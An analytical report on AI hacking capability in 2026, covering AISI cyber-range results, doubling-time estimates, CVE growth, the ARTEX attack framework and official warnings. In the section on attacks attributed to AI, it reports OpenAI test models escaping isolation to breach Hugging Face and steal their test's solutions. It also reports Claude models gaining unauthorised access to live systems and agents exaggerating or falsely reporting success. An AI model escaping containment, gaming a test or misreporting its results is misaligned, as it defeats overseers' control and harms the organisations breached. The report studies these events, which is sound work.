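Within three months, two models had completed The Last Ones, and one of them had also completed Cooling Tower.

| Reported by AISI | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| About 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not solved |
| 13 May | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
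| 13 May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on The Last Ones, as many as the best single attempt in the earlier study. Three complete runs raised that average, and the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. This suggests that some part of the range had been stopping most attempts, and that Mythos Preview could usually finish once it got past that part.

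On Cooling Tower, the first version of Mythos Preview similarly got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the industrial equipment. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. When a model gets stuck early in a long chain of steps, the test doesn't show whether it could have completed the later ones.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the later one would still have had six or more of their nine successes on The Last Ones nearly one time in five. If each version had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, the later one would have had all three successes by chance about one time in ten. Both results favor the later version, so it probably was better, but its success rate may not have doubled. GPT-5.5's change from two successes to three could easily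 be due to chance.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had come close to completing the whole attack in The Last Ones, The Decoder reported. The range was still hard enough to distinguish between weaker models. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far overall as the older Opus 4.5. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

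### Two versions of the same model

AISI's trend uses one release date and one time horizon for each model, but a developer can keep improving a model after sharing a version with AISI. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, three weeks of progress would lengthen them by only about a tenth. Mythos Preview's results seem to have improved by more than that between versions.

Testing early versions of models would not affect the doubling time if AISI tested every model at the same stage of development, because every measured horizon would be too short by the same proportion. If AISI tested some models at an earlier stage than others, the slope of the trend would change. From late 2024 to February 2026, the best models' horizon doubled about 3.2 times. Suppose AISI tested an early version of the last of these models, and the finished version's horizon was longer by half a doubling. Measured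 from the first model to the last, the horizon would then have doubled about 3.7 times, with a doubling time of about 4.1 months.

Release dates can also mislead, because a model exists before its release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched it, and a company can use a model internally for much longer before release. A constant delay would not change the doubling time, but if companies held back newer models for longer than older ones, the trend would understate the speed of progress. AISI could avoid both problems by using the date each version finished training, but it would depend on the companies for those dates.

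If the improvement between versions was real, Anthropic also improved the model again within weeks, which is evidence that Mythos Preview was not a one-off jump.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for office work, system management and research. Unlike the first two ranges, it has no deliberate way in. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the reviewers found no complete route to the goal.

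The network follows many practices that security specialists recommend. For example, administrators have a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. The models had to obtain a stored password credential for the main administrator account in the research section, which would give them control of the Windows systems there. AISI told them this goal but gave them no hints.

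Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Released | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, within the 100 million AISI allowed on The Last Ones. The "five hours" in several headlines refers to its fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long. These figures are how long the models worked, not their time horizons.

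Both Astra models succeeded every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra took about 36% as much time and cost about 39% as much as GPT-6 Astra. AISI would miss that improvement if it recorded only whether a model finished.

The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its ranges before, forming hypotheses about the systems, running experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as suggesting that they may be better than earlier models at solving problems on their own. The test may partly explain this behavior, because a model could succeed on the earlier ranges by finding a planted weakness and had less need for research. But that can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol needed to do the same research on Zero Energy and failed.

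Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote when he announced the results. AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

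AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests the second ability fairly directly, though on only one network. It provides little evidence of the first, which concerns many real systems.

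### How Zero Energy differs from a real network

The most serious flaw in the test was that AISI had misconfigured a router and did not catch the error beforehand. The models could therefore reach protected internal systems directly from their starting machine, without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise", as Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, although the models still had no login credentials.

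AISI therefore has no evidence from these runs that either model could have broken in from outside. The mistake matters less for comparisons with The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, because those attacks also begin after the intruder has gained a foothold. AISI plans to isolate the network better and test models from starting points both outside and inside it.

The network was defended only by automated software, not by a security team, which is a large omission for attacks that last so long. A security team would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical attack by GPT-6.2 Astra, and nearly two days for one by GPT-6 Astra. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, also says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

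The network also lacked some of the usual protections. Help Net Security reports that AISI turned off several Windows security features because they didn't work well in the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, protects stored login credentials, and the goal of the test was to obtain a credential. It might have made the models' task harder, but nobody can tell from these runs by how much. The network's software also had no security updates issued from September 2026 onwards, so by November it was at least two months out of date. Many real companies, though not well-run ones, are further behind.

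The goal was also narrow, because a criminal who obtained an administrator's credential would still have to find and steal valuable data, or lock the company out of its own systems, perhaps while the company was responding. Zero Energy is less demanding in this respect than The Last Ones, in which the model has to steal the data.

The Zero Energy network is unlike most company networks because it is small and has no cloud services, but this does not always make it easier to attack. A model has less to search, but it also has no employees' mistakes or outdated systems to exploit, as it would in a real company. Haigh thinks the network may be more secure than those of many real companies.

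AISI tested both models without their cyber safeguards, so the results mainly indicate what someone could do after bypassing those safeguards or with a future open-weight model of similar ability.

Other conditions held the models back, such as having no internet access to look things up. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results, and it calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The findings are a reasonable floor for what the models can do with more help, but not for their success rate against well-protected companies, because the setup error and the missing protections made this network easier to attack than AISI intended.

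### Whether April was a one-off

AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy is useful evidence on whether the spring's gains were a one-off jump or part of a faster trend, because AISI made it before seeing the results and presumably took those gains into account. But AISI was making a prediction about the network it meant to build, where a model would have to start from outside. The models solved an easier version, so the forecast may have been less wrong than it looks.

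The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain away. They came out about two months apart and presumably faced the same network with the same mistake in it, yet Sol always failed and Astra always succeeded.

All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates such differences. Imagine a 32-step attack in which every step is equally hard and a single failure ends the attempt:

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
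|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model whose success rate on each step of a long attack rises from 90% to 99% goes from almost never finishing to usually finishing. The same improvement would look modest on a test that gave credit for each step. In practice, models can recover from some failures, but they still have to complete many steps in a row to succeed.

Even after allowing for this, the gap between the two models is large. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 10% chance of completing Zero Energy on each run and GPT-6 Astra had a 75% chance, a low guess since it succeeded 11 times out of 11, then in the simple model above the failure rate at each step must have fallen about eightfold, however many steps there were. A model that fails one-eighth as often can complete an attack eight times as long with the same chance of success. That is three doublings in about two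 months, compared with 14 months on AISI's trend. A rough conversion of Irregular's results for the same two models gave about two doublings.

The calculation could be far off if most of the difficulty comes from one obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been able to do everything except get past it, and GPT-6 Astra may have learned how. A narrow improvement would then look like a huge general one. The spring results suggest that this can happen, since particular obstacles seem to have held models up on both earlier ranges. Irregular's tests are some evidence against this explanation, because GPT-6 Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a wide variety of real software.

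AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models later. It therefore can't say when a model first became able to solve the range. If Claude Mythos 5 could already solve it in July, some of the progress that appears to date from September happened earlier. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, but this claim compares results from two different networks. The claim is probably true, given how much harder Zero Energy is, but AISI would have to run Mythos Preview on Zero Energy to measure the difference.

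If growth had returned to its old pace after April, the Zero Energy results could only be explained by a second exceptional jump within five months, this time from OpenAI. That seems unlikely, and even if it happened, defenders would have just as little time to prepare.

### Why the ranges can't give a doubling time

These results are not enough to calculate a new doubling time, even though The Last Ones has a length in expert hours and models' success rates on it have risen. A success rate on a single range gives only one point on the curve from which AISI calculates a horizon. Many curves pass through that point, each with a different value of b, the rate at which a model's chances of success fall as tasks get longer.

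Mythos Preview's later version completed The Last Ones, which takes an expert about 20 hours, in six of ten attempts. Here is what that would imply about its 80% horizon for three values of b:

| b | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 hours |
| 0.5 | 5 hours |
| 0.2 | 40 minutes |

The longest of these horizons is 15 times the shortest, even before allowing for the uncertainty in a success rate based on ten attempts. To choose between them, AISI would need results on ranges of several different lengths. Results from the narrow suite would not solve the problem, because those tasks are of a different kind and AISI uses a much smaller token budget for them in its trend.

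Zero Energy is even less useful for measuring the size of an improvement, because the models AISI tested went straight from always failing to always succeeding. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts show that its true success rate is probably above about 74%, but they don't distinguish 80% from 99.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also don't show whether it was close to succeeding. A range can measure the size of an improvement only while models succeed on it some of the time, as they did on The Last Ones for a few months.

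Zero Energy also has no planned steps from which to estimate an expert's time, because its designers knew of no route to the goal. AISI can make that estimate for The Last Ones because it designed all 32 steps and can judge how long each would take a person. AISI could ask human experts to attack Zero Energy, but they might fail, or find a route that took much more or less time than the one a model used.

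Counting completed steps avoids some of these problems, because a partial attempt still gives information. At 10 million tokens, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps to 9.8 in 18 months, which works out to a doubling every seven months. But that figure doesn't measure time horizon either, because the later steps take an expert about three times as long as the earlier ones. The count also can't exceed 32, so it would have to stop doubling even if models kept improving at the same rate.

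To estimate a doubling time for long attacks, AISI would need perhaps a dozen ranges that take from a few hours to several weeks to complete, with human completion times for each. Zero Energy alone took five months to design, build and secure. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it would more than double while a range like that was being built, so AISI has to design each new range for models that don't yet exist.

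## What has been observed outside the tests

Events in 2026 are consistent with rapid growth in AI hacking capability, but they can neither confirm nor refute a doubling time of 4.7 months. People found software flaws at more than twice the 2025 rate, mostly with the help of AI, and from August criminals and state-backed groups used AI agents to break into real organisations. Attackers also exploited more flaws than in 2025, though that number grew more slowly than the number found. The capability of models, their use and the resulting damage can all grow at different speeds. For instance, a company that uses a strong model heavily to find and repair its own flaws is probably reducing the harm.

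### The surge in recorded flaws

Most publicly known software flaws get a number in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November 2026. A separate count by the website CVE.ICU reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to AI-driven searches, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

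Forecasters had expected far fewer CVEs. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reports that FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast about 59,000 in February, with a range that reached almost 118,000. FIRST raised its forecast to only 66,000 in June, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Some of the growth has causes other than better models. Two of the organisations that issue CVE numbers, including VulnCheck, had expanded their cataloguing and added old records, and there is more software each year.

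The companies that make the software do much of the searching for flaws. Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one summer update of Chrome, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). By September, Microsoft had released more patches in 2026 than in the previous two years combined, according to The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026). It fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), and over a thousand more in November, according to Clubic.

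### Finding is faster than fixing

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on what happens to AI-found flaws. In April it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws before attackers did. It also used its models to search open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for that search as of 2 November:

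| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217, because it counts only those marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of 7,349 findings. VulnCheck calls 217 fixes out of 37,966 possible flaws a staggering failure. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who haven't yet heard about most of those flaws. But VulnCheck also found that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while the models produced nearly 12,000 new findings.

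The 94% confirmation rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed. It includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check. The maintainer of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). He confirmed six, all of low severity.

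Even so, thousands of real flaws are still unfixed, and anyone with a similar model could find some of them. Fixes also protect only those who install them.

### The flaws that attackers exploit

VulnCheck keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The number of exploited flaws is growing fast in 2026 because the total number of new flaws is, although several commentators take comfort from the exploited share staying near 1.4%. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 additions to the catalogue in the first half of the year. Clubic reports that the year's total had reached 1,363 by mid-November, compared with 884 for all of 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). So VulnCheck added about 80 a month in the first half of 2026 and more than 190 a month after that. Attackers may have been exploiting some of the later additions for a while before anyone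 noticed.

The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no increase by late July, Business Standard reports. This is weak evidence that exploitation isn't rising, because it predates most of the rise in VulnCheck's figures and the catalogue is very incomplete. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against decoy machines it had put online, and only 12 of those were in the catalogue.

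Google's researchers use a much narrower count but also found an increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025. They attribute the rise to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws that vendors had already patched, not to a surge in flaws unknown to the vendors. AI may be helping attackers analyse the patches.

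The speed of exploitation is harder to measure. Garrity found the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication hardly changed, at about 200. Business Standard quotes an adviser at another firm, Recorded Future, who says the average time fell from 72 hours to 24. Both firms report a fall, but they must be measuring very different things.

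So far, flaws found with AI show no sign of being especially dangerous. Of 1,061 flaws that Garrity could trace to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. He concluded that the effect of AI had been "real but modest", but warned that exploitation often follows publication by months or years. His count also includes only reported flaws, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret.

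### Attacks attributed to AI

In July 2026 several OpenAI models that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Of the attacks observed so far, this one has the clearest link to AI, because OpenAI was running the models itself and there was no human attacker. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, OpenAI reported that the models had escaped to the internet through a previously unknown flaw and stolen the solutions to their test. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards because it expected the models to stay in an isolated environment. Business Standard reports that the intrusion took hours and would probably have taken a person weeks.

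This is good evidence that models can carry out long attacks on real systems as well as simulated ones. We can't estimate a time horizon from it, because it is one success with no matching record of failures. The harm seems small for such a striking feat. Anthropic has reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to several organisations' live systems.

An earlier case involved deliberate misuse. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, but also found that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its results to the attackers. Anthropic was best placed to describe the attack because it could see the attackers' sessions with Claude, but outsiders couldn't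 check those records.

AI-run attacks became much more common after July 2026, when a pseudonymous developer released ARTEX, a free scaffold that lets AI agents run security tests largely on their own. ARTEX doesn't include a model, so users connect one of their choice. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that attackers have used it around the world since at least August, and that some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The FBI examined servers that the attackers controlled, so its evidence that they used AI is strong.

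Most attempted intrusions seem to fail. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) describes a Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. Another group tried to get into more than 2,250 customer systems through the software company ConnectWise, and investigators found that it had compromised at least 162. The known success rates are about 4% and 7%. Infosecurity Magazine describes the ConnectWise attack as giving access to all 2,250 systems, so a victim count based on that description could be 14 times too high.

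Attacks that often fail can still do a lot of harm when attempts are cheap. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks, mostly with ARTEX, on more than 90 organisations. The attackers stole about 8.2 million records. Researchers at the security firm Check Point found agents running large-scale attacks for a few hundred dollars, though the agents also failed and reported false successes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Microsoft has linked ARTEX to Chinese and North Korean state groups but found no new attack techniques in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). ARTEX seems mainly to have increased the number of targets a few people can attack at once.

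### The attacks on public bodies

The public evidence that AI was involved in the late 2026 attacks on governments is weaker and varies by case. The European Commission confirmed on 19 November that it had faced "an AI generated cyber campaign" and had temporarily shut down several applications. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that CERT-EU detected ARTEX in that campaign, which is a specific technical reason to think AI was involved.

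Canada's government was more tentative, saying on 30 November that recent unauthorised activity in its networks "appears to be" the work of attackers with AI-enabled tools. It did not identify the attackers. The activity included a breach of the export permit system that affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*.

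Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools had enabled an attack that took some Department for Work and Pensions services offline, according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026) reports that the department itself spoke only of a cyberattack. The Jakarta Post calls the three attacks separate, while Canada's statement does not say whether its attack was linked to the others.

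News reports tend to list such cases together, which can make AI's role look larger than anyone has established. Help Net Security, for example, also mentions attacks on a US Treasury bureau and a Czech government agency, but doesn't report that anyone had blamed AI for either.

Even a firm attribution doesn't show how much of the harm AI caused. Canada's government noted that many of the techniques and flaws involved were already well known, and that AI helped attackers use them faster. Some of these intrusions might have happened anyway, a few weeks later or to fewer victims. Measuring AI's contribution would require estimating how much harm would have occurred without it, which nobody has done.

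### Who has access to capable models

Attackers mostly don't use the models at the top of AISI's chart. On the ARTEX servers the FBI examined, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributed their use to low cost, adequate ability and a lack of visible safeguards. Open-weight models will largely determine how soon the most advanced capabilities reach such attackers.

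In its July 2026 study, AISI measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier by counting the months between each model's release and the release of the closed model it matched. The main comparison used 70 of the 96 tasks in the narrow suite, to include results from older models. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on these tasks and nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks. AISI summarised the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

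The range of 4 to 7 months understates how far V4-Pro lags behind the frontier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on long attacks. Only eight of the 70 narrow tasks were at expert level, which makes the comparison least reliable for the hardest work. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

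If the frontier horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months puts the best open-weight model's horizon at between about a third and just over half of the frontier's. The gap would be wider after a jump like the one in April 2026, until an open-weight model caught up.

A likely candidate was Kimi K3, a model whose files the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release at the end of July. About a week before the planned release, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It compared Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which tests one important step of an intrusion and can't replace AISI's wider comparison. The timing mattered because a developer can add safeguards or delay a release only while it still controls the files.

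The company behind a closed model can choose its first users, monitor what people ask, ban users and withdraw the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April and held back a general release. In May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Because of the limited release, AISI's trend chart included a capability that most criminals could not buy. Defenders had it first, which helps to explain why the number of flaws found rose so much faster than the number exploited.

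Safeguards on closed models do not stop every attacker. The person who attacked several South Korean banks in autumn 2026, exposing the data of about 67,000 people, used Claude Code agents together with ARTEX. When a company releases a model's weights, it permanently loses nearly all control over the model, because users can run copies privately and often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Safeguards on the best closed models mainly delay misuse, by roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up.

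AISI found that V4-Pro was about as capable on narrow tasks as the frontier models of November 2025, and the cheaper Flash models are presumably weaker. If most attackers in autumn 2026 were using models like these, they did not yet have the capabilities behind the jump that AISI measured in April, and their attacks are weak evidence of what attackers could do with a model like Mythos Preview.

### Why these figures can't give a doubling time

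The counts grew at very different rates. The table uses July figures from Business Standard for the two companies. The other rows extend the average pace so far in 2026 to the end of the year.

| Count | Growth from 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Flaws fixed in a summer Chrome update | 39-fold |
| Flaws fixed in Oracle's July update | 4.7-fold |
| All recorded flaws (CVE.ICU) | 2.3-fold |
| Exploited flaws (VulnCheck) | 1.8-fold |
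| Exploited flaws (Google) | 1.7-fold |

AISI's trend of 5.9-fold growth a year falls between Chrome's figure and Oracle's, but one could as easily pick a row that made AISI's estimate look far too high or far too low. Google's monthly totals for all newly disclosed flaws, which Greig gives as 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August, imply a doubling time of about 6.4 months. The apparent similarity to AISI's figure means very little, because Google's totals are counts of flaws, while AISI's trend is in the length of tasks a model can manage. A model that can manage longer tasks may find harder flaws without finding more of them.

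The number of flaws found also depends on how many are left to find. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. One model finds 300 of them, its successor can find 600, and a third can find 800. If the owner fixes each batch, the three models add 300, 300 and 200 flaws to the records, so the count levels off and then falls even though the models keep improving. Much of the 2026 surge could be old flaws that models have only recently become able to find. If so, the surge won't continue at this pace, however capable the models become.

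People still have to check, report and catalogue most flaws. According to Help Net Security, FIRST has observed that dips in the published count are often just due to staff illness or holidays. The industry also usually keeps a new flaw private for 90 days, or until some time after a fix is ready, so Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* calls disclosed flaws a lagging indicator of what models can do. If the queue for human review keeps growing, as Anthropic's has, the published count will also grow more slowly than the number of flaws models find.

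The number of attacks is no better as a measure, and could neither confirm nor refute AISI's estimate. If twice as many criminals start using the same model, incidents may double without any progress in AI. The release of ARTEX probably had a similar effect, because it made existing models much easier to use for attacks. Victims also notice only some intrusions, and can rarely tell which model an attacker used or how much a person helped. Defenders are using AI to repair flaws, so successful attacks could become rarer even while models improve quickly.

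### What evidence would help

A better measure would keep the targets the same while the models change. Researchers could take old versions of real programs, choose flaws that became public only after the models' training ended, and give each model the same token budget. If they also timed experts on the same flaws, they could calculate a time horizon for work on real software. OpenAI's test with 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine is close to this, but it would need completion times for human experts and models from several years.

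Real attacks could provide the same kind of data if investigators recorded more about them. The ARTEX servers that the FBI and Check Point examined may hold much of this information, including which model the attacker chose, how many targets it tried, how far it got and when a person stepped in. An expert could then estimate how long each completed stage would take a human. The targets would still change from month to month, and attackers would drop any that became too difficult.

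Decoy networks would solve that problem. VulnCheck already runs vulnerable machines online to see what attackers do to them. A group such as AISI could keep several identical networks online for years, with unchanged defences, and record how far AI-driven intruders get each quarter. This would measure the models attackers actually use, with the safeguards and budget limits they face. It would probably miss the most careful intruders, who check for decoys before they start.

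## How governments and security agencies have read the evidence

During 2026, officials in Britain and allied countries concluded that AI was making cyber attacks faster and cheaper, and that organisations should strengthen their defences quickly. These conclusions give only limited support to AISI's estimated growth rate, because the British government's main statements about AI capability, in April and December, rest largely on AISI's own tests. The NCSC's annual review is more independent because it also uses secret intelligence and records of real incidents, but it mainly covers attackers rather than how fast models are improving.

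### The ministers' letter of April 2026

On 15 April, Liz Kendall and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that AISI had assessed frontier model capabilities as "doubling every 4 months, compared to every 8 months previously". They added that AISI had found Mythos Preview substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had tested before.

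AISI published its estimate of 4.7 months four weeks after the letter, so the letter's readers could not check the ministers' figure of four months when it appeared. AISI's estimate rounds to five months. A doubling time of four months implies eightfold growth a year instead of 5.9-fold, and it falls just outside the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months that AISI got by leaving out one model at a time. The ministers may have had a newer internal figure that included Mythos Preview, but AISI was still giving 4.7 months in July.

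A bigger problem is that the ministers did not explain what was doubling. AISI's figure was for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, but "frontier model capabilities" could mean everything AI does. A business leader might reasonably have thought that the number of attacks, or the damage from them, was doubling every four months. The comparison with "every 8 months previously" also makes it sound as if the pace had suddenly doubled, but AISI had called eight months an upper bound, and its two estimates cover different periods.

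The ministers expressed no uncertainty. They wrote that "the trajectory is clear" and asked firms to plan for rapid increases over the next year, although AISI warns against using its curve as a forecast. But their prediction was much less specific than the number they based it on, and AISI's results by December supported it. They also called the government's assessment "independently verified". AISI is independent of the AI companies, but nobody outside AISI can rerun its private tasks.

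In the letter, the ministers made three requests: to discuss cyber risk at board level, to get Cyber Essentials (a government-backed certificate for basic protections), and to follow the NCSC's advice and sign up for its free warning service. They acknowledged that they would recommend the same steps against ordinary attacks, so none depends on the doubling time.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, passed the letter on to operators of essential services. In *Ofcom letter to operators of an essential service*, Black told them that Ofcom expected them to follow the NCSC's advice and would contact them to review their progress.

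### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June, the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint warning, published in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which share intelligence.

They used the phrase about months and years twice, with different meanings. First, they forecast that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months. Nobody could check this forecast, because they did not name an ability or a date. Later, they warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". This is advice about how often to review risks, and it is sound even at AISI's older, slower estimate. With that estimate's doubling time of eight months, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold between annual reviews.

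ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), the Australian agency's own summary, says assumptions also go out of date because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

The agency heads cited no tests or figures and gave no probabilities. They may have relied on secret intelligence, AISI's published results or both, so their agreement can't count as separate confirmation of AISI's finding. The statement may be so general because all six agencies had to agree on its wording.

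They asked leaders to disconnect systems that don't need outside access, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported technology, tighten access controls and rehearse for incidents. They conceded that none of these steps was new. They also urged defenders to use AI themselves. In CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, the US congressman Andrew Garbarino likewise argued that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure need advanced American models to find flaws before their adversaries do.

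### The NCSC's annual review of November 2026

The NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, covering the year to the end of August. The NCSC expects AI mainly to speed up and scale existing attack techniques. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports that the AI use the NCSC had observed in real attacks had not made any new class of attack possible.

This conclusion is based partly on the NCSC's casework. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave support in 337 cases. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of a valid account.

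Alongside the review, the NCSC published a separate assessment of AI threats up to 2028. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) describes its sources as classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open material. The classified intelligence may reveal things that no model test could, such as what a hostile state is planning, but outsiders can't judge how good it is.

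The NCSC also stated its confidence more precisely than the ministers or the Five Eyes agencies had. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the agency judged it "highly likely" that criminals seeking money would use AI-powered malware against critical infrastructure, such as power stations and hospitals, by 2028. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. The forecast is more useful because it gives an event, a date and a probability, so people can later check it, though investigators may struggle to tell whether particular malware was AI-powered.

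In an earlier forecast, covering the period to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI-enabled tools would let more state and non-state attackers use AI for intrusions. This happened in the summer of 2026 with the free tool ARTEX. One correct forecast can't show that events the NCSC calls "highly likely" happen 80% to 90% of the time, and this one was fairly easy to get right.

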